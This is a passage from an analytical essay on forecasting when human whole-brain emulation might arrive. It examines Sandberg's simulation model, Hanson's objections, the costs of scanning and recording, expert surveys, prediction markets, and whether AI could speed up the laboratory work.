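The published results allow some rough checks. One is on the share of runs that never have enough hardware. We can estimate this share by combining the reconstructed probabilities for the levels with an approximate distribution of ceilings, a lopsided bell curve that matches the published median and 90% range for 2100. Another check is possible in the exponential version because hardware is nearly always the last requirement to be met. For this check we can assume a compartmental model, a budget of about $30 million, Sandberg and Bostrom's figure of 1 MIPS per dollar in 2007,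 and growth of 30% to 35% a year, Nordhaus's estimate for the period since 1900.

| Result | With conversion | Without conversion | Published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never, Koh and Magee data | 5% | 19% | 20% |
| Never, Nordhaus data | 39% | 77% | 51% |
| Median, exponential version | 2072 to 2082 | 2118 to 2134 | 2115 |

The first and last rows are more consistent with a missing conversion, and the middle row is somewhat more consistent with a correct one. The calculations are crude, and the Nordhaus results come from earlier versions of the paper, which may have used a different program. Determining whether the conversion was missing would require the original code.

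If the units were mixed, the main version's hardware dates would be too late. Its median curve gains about 21 orders of magnitude between 2007 and 2100, an average of one every four and a half years, so correcting for a factor of a million would move the dates roughly 27 years earlier. The correction would also reduce the share of runs that never succeed from 20% to about 5%.

The median arrival date would move much less, because scanning and neuroscience would still take time. Even with unlimited computing from the start, the reconstructed steps for research, scanning and neuroscience give a median of about 2053, so correcting the units could bring the median of 2064 forward by at most about 11 years. Neuroscience would probably replace hardware as the requirement most often met last.

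### How many emulations $1 million would buy

For each run, Sandberg also calculates how many emulations $1 million could run when the first one becomes possible, a quantity he calls the overshoot. He uses $1 million because an emulation at around that price begins to compete economically with human workers.

When hardware arrives last, the project's whole budget, between $1 million and $1 billion, buys exactly one emulation, so the overshoot is always between 0.001 and 1. In run B above, $10 million buys one emulation in 2082, so $1 million buys a tenth of one. Emulations would start out rare and expensive, and become common only as computing got cheaper.

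If neuroscience or scanning arrives last, computing may have become sufficient years earlier and kept getting cheaper since. In run A, $1 million in 2055 buys enough computing to run about 140 copies of an emulation side by side. If the software could spread one brain over that much hardware, it could instead run a single emulation up to 140 times faster than real time. Either would change the economy much more abruptly than one slow, expensive emulation.

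The densest half of the simulated runs have overshoots below 1,000. But the overshoot is in the billions or higher in a quarter of the runs, and 10^16 or more in a tenth. These extreme cases combine an unexpectedly simple brain with a late breakthrough and a very optimistic hardware curve. Sandberg says it is unclear how plausible they are.

The largest figures are hard to believe because of the energy they would require. Davidson and colleagues derive a limit of 3 × 10^19 operations per joule from Landauer's principle. At that limit, a spiking model would draw about 0.03 watts, and running 10^16 of them would take over 300 terawatts, more than ten times as much power as humanity now uses. Even the median hardware curve has this problem by 2100, when it reaches 7.7 × 10^20 MIPS per dollar. A computer at the same limit would then draw about 26 megawatts per dollar of its price, unless it used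 reversible computing.

Sandberg estimates energy use by extending the historical trend in computing per unit of energy. Most of the simulated emulations use more power than a human brain, and some use more than the world's current electricity production. But the cost of electricity does not affect the arrival date, and the model samples energy efficiency separately from price-performance, so a run can have computers that are very cheap to buy but very inefficient. If the budget also had to cover electricity, emulation would arrive later in the runs limited by hardware, and far fewer runs would have extreme power use.

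### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson welcomed the model on the blog Overcoming Bias but objected to two of its assumptions. The first is that the cost of computing follows an S-curve down to a permanent floor. In the version Hanson read, which used the Nordhaus data, costs came close to that floor by about 2040. The second is that the money available for an emulation project never grows, which Hanson took to imply that economic growth stops too. Together, the assumptions give a large chance that emulation will never be affordable, which Hanson called "crazy implausible". He accepted that physical limits exist and that progress may slow, but doubted that artificial computing would stop getting cheaper while it still cost far more than the brain's.

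The exponential version partly answers this. In it, Sandberg grants that a physical limit need not set a minimum economic cost, because a rich enough civilisation could afford enormous resources. Without the floor, every run eventually succeeds. But the exponential also grows too slowly, for the historical reasons above, so this version doesn't isolate the effect of removing the floor.

A fairer test would keep the growth rate of about 50% a year since 1940 and have no ceiling. With the units converted and a starting point of 1 MIPS per dollar in 2007, a project with about $30 million could afford a compartmental model in 2055. This is close to 2053, the median for scanning and neuroscience alone. Removing the floor can therefore make emulation both more likely and earlier, as Hanson would expect. The date of 2115 reflects the data on mechanical calculators more than any problem with his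 objection.

The exponential version keeps the budget fixed over time. Letting it grow with the economy would change little this century. At 3% a year, a budget takes 78 years to grow tenfold, which would make the running example's dates before 2100 at most about seven years earlier. Over longer periods, some runs that the model counts as never succeeding would succeed very late. If computing levelled off while still a thousand times too expensive, 3% growth would close the gap in about 230 years.

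The upper limit of $1 billion also looks low now, regardless of economic growth. The 100,000 chips in xAI's Colossus cluster cost $2.6 billion at $26,000 each. Raising the limit would increase the chance of success more than slow economic growth would.

A reader on Overcoming Bias defended the model's pessimistic results by pointing out that Hanson had compared the wrong things. The model implies only that using proteins may always be cheaper than computing what proteins do, which is quite plausible for the finest levels of detail. It doesn't imply that biological brains will always be the cheapest way to think, because artificial minds that work differently could still be cheap.

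Another proposal in the same discussion was to model the trend with separate exponentials for separate periods, with slow growth before 1940, fast growth afterwards and an uncertain third rate in the future. A commenter, evidently Sandberg, had tried something similar and found that the data couldn't constrain it. If the curve can bend at a date for which there are no data, it can turn in any direction and still fit the past perfectly. The commenter suggested asking experts to estimate the ceiling instead and sampling it from their answers.

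That suggestion seems right. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg and colleagues similarly advise forecasters to rely on knowledge of the process that causes growth to slow, and to trust a ceiling only if independent evidence supports it. A modern version of the model could draw the chip technology first and then a ceiling for it, using estimates like the one by Ho and colleagues for CMOS.

### False precision

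A result like "2.4% before 2040" looks more precise than it is. With 100,000 runs, chance alone would move the median by only about a month, while choosing a different curve moves it by 51 years. A million runs would reduce the variation due to chance but wouldn't make the results more accurate.

Sandberg writes that readers should be very skeptical of the predictions, and that in many ways the model merely combines probability distributions that are his own guesses. The neuroscience delay is the clearest example. He thinks there is probably no way to estimate it, because researchers will learn which past projects it resembles only after they have made much of the progress. The delay's standard deviation of 30 years reflects that ignorance, but the model still uses it to calculate dates.

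One advantage of the model over simply stating a date is that it combines several uncertain requirements correctly, provided that the inputs are reasonable. People are bad at doing this in their heads. If three independent tasks each have an even chance of being finished by 2050, the chance that all three are finished by then is one in eight. Someone who pictures the typical date for each task will probably guess too early a date for the whole project.

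The model also makes disagreements easier to locate. Two people who predict emulation in 2050 and 2090 may disagree about neurons, budgets or chips. If they both write down their inputs, they can swap them one at a time and see which one accounts for the 40-year gap. Hanson could object to the cost floor without disputing anything about the brain, and Sandberg could respond by changing one step.

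Readers can also check an explicit model for errors in ways they can't check a date that someone simply stated. They can find a possible confusion of units, for example, or test a result against physics, such as a dollar's worth of hardware that draws 26 megawatts.

A model like this is also easier to update than a single predicted date, which comes with no rule for how far to move it. The 2014 model assumes that serious work on whole-brain scanning starts between 2014 and 2044. If it has not started by 2026, the program should draw the start date from the remaining 18 years. Assuming unlimited computing power, this moves the median emulation date from about 2053 to about 2058, even if nothing else has changed.

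These advantages depend on the model's structure, and some of its simplifications probably make the spread of dates too narrow. In the model, the level of detail affects only the computing requirement, but a metabolite-level emulation would presumably also need a more informative scan and more neuroscience. Linking all three requirements to the level of detail would produce later dates in the runs that need fine detail without delaying the others. Sandberg suggests a different link, in which good scans speed up neuroscience and neuroscience improves scanning. This could bring some dates forward.

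The model may also leave out requirements. Alstott (2014), in *Will We Hit a Wall?*, argues that most forecasts of brain emulation consider only a fraction of the technologies it depends on, and that the others may include slow-moving bottlenecks. Sandberg's model has three requirements that take time, and emulation arrives only when the last is met. Adding a fourth could therefore make a run's date later, but never earlier.

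## When computing is not the last thing to arrive

Brain emulation requires a scanned brain and a model to run, as well as a fast enough computer. Sandberg's simulation therefore takes the latest of three dates, for hardware, scanning and neuroscience, and a forecaster can do the same by hand. Suppose scanning and neuroscience are both ready in 2060, whatever level of detail an emulation needs. With $1 million, the running example changes as follows.

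| | Weight | Computing ready | Emulation possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spiking | 40% | 2040 | 2060 |
| Compartmental | 40% | 2068 | 2068 |
| Metabolite | 20% | 2089 | 2089 |
| Mean | | 2061 | 2069 |
| Standard deviation | | 19 years | 11 years |

Waiting for the laboratory work removes the early dates, moving the 10th percentile from 2040 to 2060, but the median stays at 2068 and the 90th percentile at 2089.

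If computing is ready before the scan, some uncertainty about the brain no longer affects the emulation date. A spiking model might need anything from 10^17 to 10^20 FLOP/s, which puts its computing date between 2033 and 2054. If the scan isn't ready until 2060, every value in that range gives the same emulation date. So does any requirement up to about 7 × 10^20 FLOP/s, which covers most of the range for compartmental models. Above that threshold, the requirement still affects the date, and a compartmental model that needs 10^22 FLOP/s and a metabolite-level model that needs 10^25 are 21 years apart. With the lower, overlapping ranges for each level, computing arrives last in only about 31% of cases.

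Without the 2060 limit, spending $1 billion on computers instead of $1 million moves every date 21 years earlier and leaves the spread unchanged. With the limit and the larger budget, the three dates become 2060, 2060 and 2068, and the standard deviation falls from 11 years to 3. A rich project can therefore remove most of the uncertainty that comes from neural detail, but it can't get an emulation before 2060 by buying more computers.

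Which requirement arrives last also affects how much warning there is. Sandberg expects plenty of warning if hardware is last, because researchers will have emulated smaller animals first. If neuroscience is last, a breakthrough could come suddenly, after years in which the field seemed stuck.

### Uncertain dates for the laboratory work

Nobody knows when the laboratory work will be finished, so it needs a distribution of its own. If its date is independent of the computing date, the two probabilities multiply:

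P(emulation by year t) = P(computing ready by t) × P(everything else ready by t)

Suppose everything else is equally likely to be ready at any time from 2040 to 2080. The chance of an emulation by 2060 is then 40% × 50% = 20%, and the chance by 2068 is 80% × 70% = 56%. Computing is ready in 2061 on average and everything else in 2060, but the average date of an emulation is 2070, so using the later of the two averages would give a date nine years too early.

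*The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014) lists four requirements: scanning the brain, translating the scan into a model, running the model, and simulating a body and an environment for it. None of Sandberg's three dates covers simulating the body and environment, though this may well be the easiest requirement.

### How detail affects scanning and understanding

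The dates are probably not independent, since a finer model also needs a more informative scan. Electron microscopes show the shapes of synapses but not which receptor proteins they contain. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that light microscopes can resolve synapses, can also show proteins. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that the method can show four to six kinds of protein in one imaging pass and up to 20 with repeated staining, with the cost rising in proportion to the number of rounds.

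To see how this affects the forecast, suppose scanning is ready in 2050 for a spiking model, 2070 for a compartmental model and 2090 for a metabolite-level model. That is ten years after computing for the spiking model and slightly after it for the other two. The table compares this case with one in which scanning has the same 40%, 40% and 20% chances of being ready on those dates, but the date does not depend on the level that computing requires.

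| | Scanning depends on the level | Scanning is independent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emulation by 2050 | 40% | 16% |
| Emulation by 2070 | 80% | 64% |
| Emulation after 2070 | 20% | 36% |
| Mean date | 2066 | 2074 |
| Standard deviation | 15 years | 14 years |

Positive correlation makes early dates more likely and late dates less likely. In the independent version, a brain that is easy to compute can still be hard to scan, and one such difficulty is enough to cause a long delay. Linking the difficulties makes them tend to occur in the same scenarios, so fewer scenarios have any.

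This result depends on keeping the overall chances for scanning the same. A forecaster might instead start by assuming that scanning will be ready in 2050 at every level, then realise that a metabolite-level scan will take until 2100. That correction moves the last date from 2089 to 2100 and does not change the others, so it lengthens the late tail.

A modeller who copies the brain's parts in finer detail, however, may need less theory about what they do together. *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026), an essay by neuroscientists in The Transmitter, proposes trying this on the worm *C. elegans* by mapping its molecules as well as its wiring and building a model from the bottom up. The approach would then be extended to zebrafish larvae, mice and perhaps humans.

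Suppose, then, that neuroscientists know enough to build a metabolite-level model in 2050, a compartmental one in 2065 and a spiking one only in 2080. Combined with the computing dates and the linked scanning dates, the latest requirement for each level is:

- spiking: 2080, waiting for neuroscience
- compartmental: 2070, waiting for scanning
- metabolite: 2090, waiting for scanning

The spiking model now arrives after the compartmental one. But if a spiking model would be enough, so would a compartmental one, and builders could use that in 2070 instead of waiting. The forecast is therefore an 80% chance of 2070 and a 20% chance of 2090, with a standard deviation of eight years. In general, a forecaster should find the date when each level's last requirement arrives, then take the earliest of those dates among the levels that would work.

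Finer models may not need less understanding in practice. The rules by which synapses change over hours and days are among the least understood aspects of the brain's workings, and drugs, hormones and sleep all affect them through molecular machinery. Researchers could use detailed simulations of single synapses to work out these rules, then put them into a much coarser model of the whole brain. The finished emulation would then not have to compute the fine detail.

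### What researchers can record

Laboratory data are currently further behind than computers. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, lists more and better experimental data as the main need, ahead of hardware or algorithms. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but a model also needs numbers for the strength of those connections and for how each neuron responds. Researchers mostly get these numbers by recording living neurons and adjusting the model until its behavior matches the recordings.

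Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* estimates the largest share of each animal's neurons that anyone has recorded individually and simultaneously.

| Animal | Neurons | Share recorded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | 50% |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | 80% |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 1% |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1% to 2% |
| Human | 86 billion | About 0% |

Even the 80% figure for zebrafish makes the data look better than they are, because those recordings measure each neuron only about once a second, far too slowly to catch individual spikes. The worm figure is for animals that can't move. When worms crawl freely, the share falls below a third, because the head swings too fast for the software to keep track of the cells.

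We can also apply the crossing-date formula to recording. Schons suggests measuring every neuron 200 times a second, which for a human brain means 1.7 × 10^13 measurements a second. The largest optical recordings cover about a million mouse neurons 20 times a second, or 2 × 10^7 measurements a second, which leaves a gap of 5.9 orders of magnitude. According to the summary, data collection has improved about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. That is 14 years per factor of ten, twice as long as the running example assumes for computing, and at that rate the gap would close around 2111. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate a hundredfold improvement since 2008, or about 8.5 years per factor of ten, which would close the gap in 2076.

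Even 2111 may be too early, because methods that can distinguish single neurons reach only a few millimetres of tissue, and physics may not allow the trend to continue. Schons thinks that whole-brain recording in mice may not happen until late this century, if at all, and that in humans it could take centuries or prove impossible.

The alternative is to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure. Researchers would record small pieces of tissue, map the same pieces, and train an AI system to predict the activity from the map. They could then apply the system to a whole brain that nobody had recorded. A 2021 study of mouse cortex provides some evidence for this approach, as it found that the size of a synapse predicts its strength. But Schons calls the general approach speculative and unproven, and the data to test it are expensive. The first map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain with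 matching recordings cost about $100 million.

If this works, human emulation doesn't have to wait for whole-brain recording. Otherwise, the wait could last beyond 2100, even if a spiking model is enough and computers are cheap. Forecasters should probably treat these as separate scenarios, because a single bell curve for "neuroscience" puts most of its probability on dates between them.

Progress in 2026 has mostly involved insects. Researchers now have a complete, seamless wiring diagram of a male fly's brain and nerve cord (Janelia Research Campus, *Male CNS Connectome*). In March, Eon Systems connected a spiking model of a fly brain to a simulated body that walks and grooms itself. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the model has no rules for changing its synapses, so it can't form memories.

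### What a wiring diagram costs

Mapping is more advanced than recording, and its cost is easier to forecast. Reconstructing one neuron cost about $16,500 for the first worm map, finished in 1986, and costs about $100 for zebrafish larvae today. Mouse neurons are larger and more complicated, and still cost more than $1,000 each. Most of the cost is paying people to proofread the computer's tracing, which can take 40 hours or more for a single mouse neuron.

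The price per neuron fell from $16,500 to $100 over 39 years, or by a factor of ten about every 18 years. At 10 cents per neuron, a human map would cost $8.6 billion, similar to the largest scientific projects of the past. That price is four orders of magnitude below today's price for mice, so extrapolating the trend gives a date in the mid-2090s.

A bottom-up estimate, which lists the steps of a project and adds up their costs instead of extending a trend, gives a very different picture. Zanichelli and colleagues published a calculator for this, the Budget Guesstimator. The user picks an animal and an imaging method, and it calculates a cost for each part of the project. All the formulas and inputs are public, so anyone who thinks storage will be cheaper or tracing slower can change that number and see how the estimate changes.

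Schons used a similar budget template for a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres, assuming a five-year project with $50 million of microscopes, 1,000 H100 chips and $150,000 a year for each employee. Schons finds that a mouse map could cost less than $50 million, or under a dollar per neuron, if software removes nearly all the proofreading. The summary's projection also approaches $1 per neuron by 2030. On the historical trend, getting from $1,000 to $1 per neuron would take more than 50 years.

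The $50 million figure depends on favourable assumptions, though. Setting up the project costs $150 million to $250 million, and each brain adds $30 million to $90 million. Even with the lowest estimates, a project would have to map eight mouse brains before the average cost per brain, including setup, fell below $50 million, and with the highest estimates it would never fall that low.

The proofreading assumption is more plausible than it sounds. An earlier estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research funder, implied about 100,000 person-years of human work for one mouse brain. In 2025 Google Research released PATHFINDER, a tracing tool that would raise proofreading speed 84-fold. That would leave about 1,200 person-years, or $180 million at the template's salary. One more improvement of similar size would make the cost minor. E11 Bio (2024), a nonprofit research organisation, is trying to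 avoid proofreading by giving each neuron its own combination of proteins, which works like a barcode. It estimates that this could address 95% of current costs.

But removing 95% of the cost only makes the project 20 times cheaper. Imaging and storage then make up most of the remaining cost, and further progress depends on them. A human brain scan would take up about a zettabyte (10^21 bytes), at least 1% of the world's data storage by Schons's figures. Bottom-up estimates are good at showing where the next bottleneck will be, but less good at predicting dates, because the user still has to guess when each improvement will happen.

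### Dates from experts and forecasters

Another approach is to ask people for a date directly. Schons thinks a good emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons could arrive in three to eight years, for about $100 million. If that succeeds, Schons expects a convincing mouse emulation for about $1 billion in the 2030s and a human one for tens of billions of dollars by the late 2040s. Schons calls these numbers optimistic and allows that costs could be ten times as high and that the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer, which extends the range to the late 2090s.

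This forecast is for a generic human emulation. Schons expects builders to combine data from many people, because no single brain will supply enough, and considers copying a particular person a further, more speculative step. The budget also assumes cheaper methods than today's. Extrapolating from mice, Schons estimates that the first human wiring diagram alone would cost about $100 billion at current microscope and storage prices.

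Computing fits this schedule fairly well. In the running example, $1 billion buys enough computing for a compartmental model in 2047, which would be a small part of a budget of tens of billions. Only a need to simulate metabolites would clearly delay the schedule.

Neuroscientists as a group expect a much longer wait. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 of them in 2024 (*What are memories made of?*, 2025). Of these, 33 specialized in how the brain stores memories, and 279 had presented work at COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. The researchers asked participants for the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated at least one member of each species.

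| Species | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

These are the median answers. Participants chose from a list that jumped from 2095 to 2125, so the human median is only accurate to within a decade or two. They could also answer "Never", so these dates, unlike Sandberg's, are not conditional on emulation being possible.

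The survey also set a higher standard than Schons does. It defined an emulation as a digital brain that behaves indistinguishably from the biological brain it copies, which amounts to emulating an individual. That explains part of the gap between 2125 and the late 2040s, but probably not all of it. The survey's median dates for emulating a worm and a human are 80 years apart, while Schons expects the step from a fly or fish to a human to take about 15 to 20 years, so the main disagreement seems to be over how hard it is to scale up.

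Other survey questions are relevant to how much detail a scan needs. About 70% of participants agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of connections and synaptic strengths rather than molecular details. Yet a majority also thought that reading a memory from a preserved brain would require measuring the types and locations of at least some individual molecules. These answers are compatible, because a model may need only one number for a synapse's strength, while obtaining that number requires counting receptor proteins. If so, scanning could be difficult even when computing is easy, which weakens the correlation between the two.

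Participants disagreed widely about whether structure is enough. Their median estimate was a 40% chance that someone could in principle build an emulation from a preserved brain using recordings from other members of the species. If researchers had also recorded that particular brain while it was alive, the median rose to 62%. On the easier question of whether a preserved brain would retain enough information to decode at least some memories, answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so few participants gave an estimate near the median of 41%.

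Only 12% of the memory specialists and 7% of the conference group responded. The invitation mentioned memory but not emulation, so emulation enthusiasts had no special reason to take part. Still, the participants are experts on brains rather than on forecasting or the cost of computing.

Metaculus forecasts fall in between. In October 2025 the median for *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) was November 2073, from 173 forecasters, and Metaculus showed a range from 2042 to 2207. In a related question, forecasters expected the first emulation to cost $7,620 per hour of experience. Over three years of continuous use, that is about $200 million, well within the range of budgets in Sandberg's model.

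Two questions on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, have stricter or stranger conditions. Traders put *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?* at 38%. A yes requires a scanned brain whose emulation appears to behave like a human brain, and the question counts only if nobody has built human-level AI by other means first. Traders put *Human whole brain emulation before 2100?* at 80%, even though a yes requires more than 75% of philosophers of mind to agree that the person's identity survived. Philosophers might not reach that level of agreement even about a perfect emulation. Both markets have few traders, so they deserve little weight.

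| Forecast | Date or probability | What counts as success | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sandberg | Median 2064 | One emulation running in real time | Emulation arrives at all |
| Schons | Late 2040s, possibly 20 to 50 years later | A convincing generic human brain | A small-brain emulation works first |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | Median 2125 | Behaviour indistinguishable from the original's | None |
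| Metaculus | Median 2073 | A human brain emulated "in full" | None in the question's title |
| Manifold, before 2053 | 38% | Appears to behave like a human brain | No human-level AI first |
| Manifold, before 2100 | 80% | Philosophers agree that identity survives | None |

If we count the runs that never succeed, Sandberg's median is in the early 2070s, almost exactly the Metaculus date. But this may be a coincidence, since hardware arrives last in most of Sandberg's successful runs, while current evidence suggests that data are the bigger problem.

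### Whether AI would speed up the laboratory work

All these dates could be too late if AI takes over much of the research. Schons expects AI to help enormously with some steps but doubts that the whole project will speed up as much. Emulating a brain takes dozens of steps that depend on one another, and many involve handling tissue, where chemistry and physics set the pace. Researchers need years of practice to do some of this work well. Equipment is expensive, and experiments on human brains raise ethical problems. New discoveries could also make the task harder, for example if a model turned out to need hundreds of molecular labels per neuron instead of a few.

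How far AI could bring the date forward depends mostly on the share of the laboratory work it can't speed up. Suppose that work would take the 34 years from 2026 to 2060, and AI makes half of it ten times faster. The total falls to about 19 years, which brings the date forward to 2045. Even if AI did that half instantly, the date would only move to 2043.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* makes the case that this share is small. The essay agrees with Schons that emulation is decades away without advanced AI, and it accepts that some steps have a minimum duration. But it measures these in months. With superintelligent AI, it allows:

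- 3 to 12 months to work out how neurons respond and change, since each batch of cultured neurons takes one to three months to mature
- 2 to 4 months to scan, emulate and check at least one mouse brain
- 2 to 4 months to scan a human brain

The steps must happen mostly in order, so together they take 7 to 20 months. Overall, the essay concludes more cautiously that emulation could follow human-level AI by several years, but probably not by only several months.

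Scanning a human brain in one year would take about 16,000 microscopes, and doing it in three months would take four times as many. The estimate assumes a microscope that nobody has built yet, one that combines the speed of the fastest current designs with the sharpness of slower ones. Today's sharp microscopes would need about 900,000 machine-years. Scanning also destroys the brain, so if the team discovers afterwards that it missed an important protein, it has to start again with another brain.

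Cheaper computing could let simulations replace some of the experiments. The essay estimates that simulating a synapse molecule by molecule currently costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as measuring one in the laboratory. If hardware costs fall tenfold every seven years, that alone would close the gap in 21 to 28 years, and better algorithms could close it sooner. Progress in neuroscience would then depend partly on the hardware trend, which is another reason not to treat the arrival dates of the two as independent.

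The two views differ mainly in how many attempts they expect. A single round of growing neurons, scanning a mouse and testing the model might take less than a year with enough machines. The essay's timeline is roughly right if three rounds are enough, but if each failure reveals another missing detail and it takes thirty, Schons's estimate of decades is more realistic, even with excellent AI. Testing whether an emulation learns normally over months also takes months, because the animal it is compared with can't be sped up.

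Faster laboratory work would make the level of detail important again. If AI brought scanning and neuroscience forward to 2045, the running example's dates would be 2045, 2068 and 2089, with a standard deviation of 17 years instead of 11. Computing would be the last requirement to arrive in 60% of cases. The spread would shrink only if AI improved computers as well. If price-performance grew tenfold every 3.5 years instead of every seven, the dates would be 2045, 2047 and 2058.

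Metaculus forecasters seem to expect AI long before emulation. *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence?* (2016) stands at 1%. Their median of 2073 for emulation would be hard to explain if they thought it would follow within a few years of human-level AI, unless they expect that AI to be decades away too. They may doubt that AI can speed up the laboratory work that much, and they may also doubt that anyone will pay for emulation. By the essay's estimate, an early emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run, far more than a human worker or an AI system doing the same job, so a project could have the computers, the scan and the neuroscience and still lack a reason to build one.
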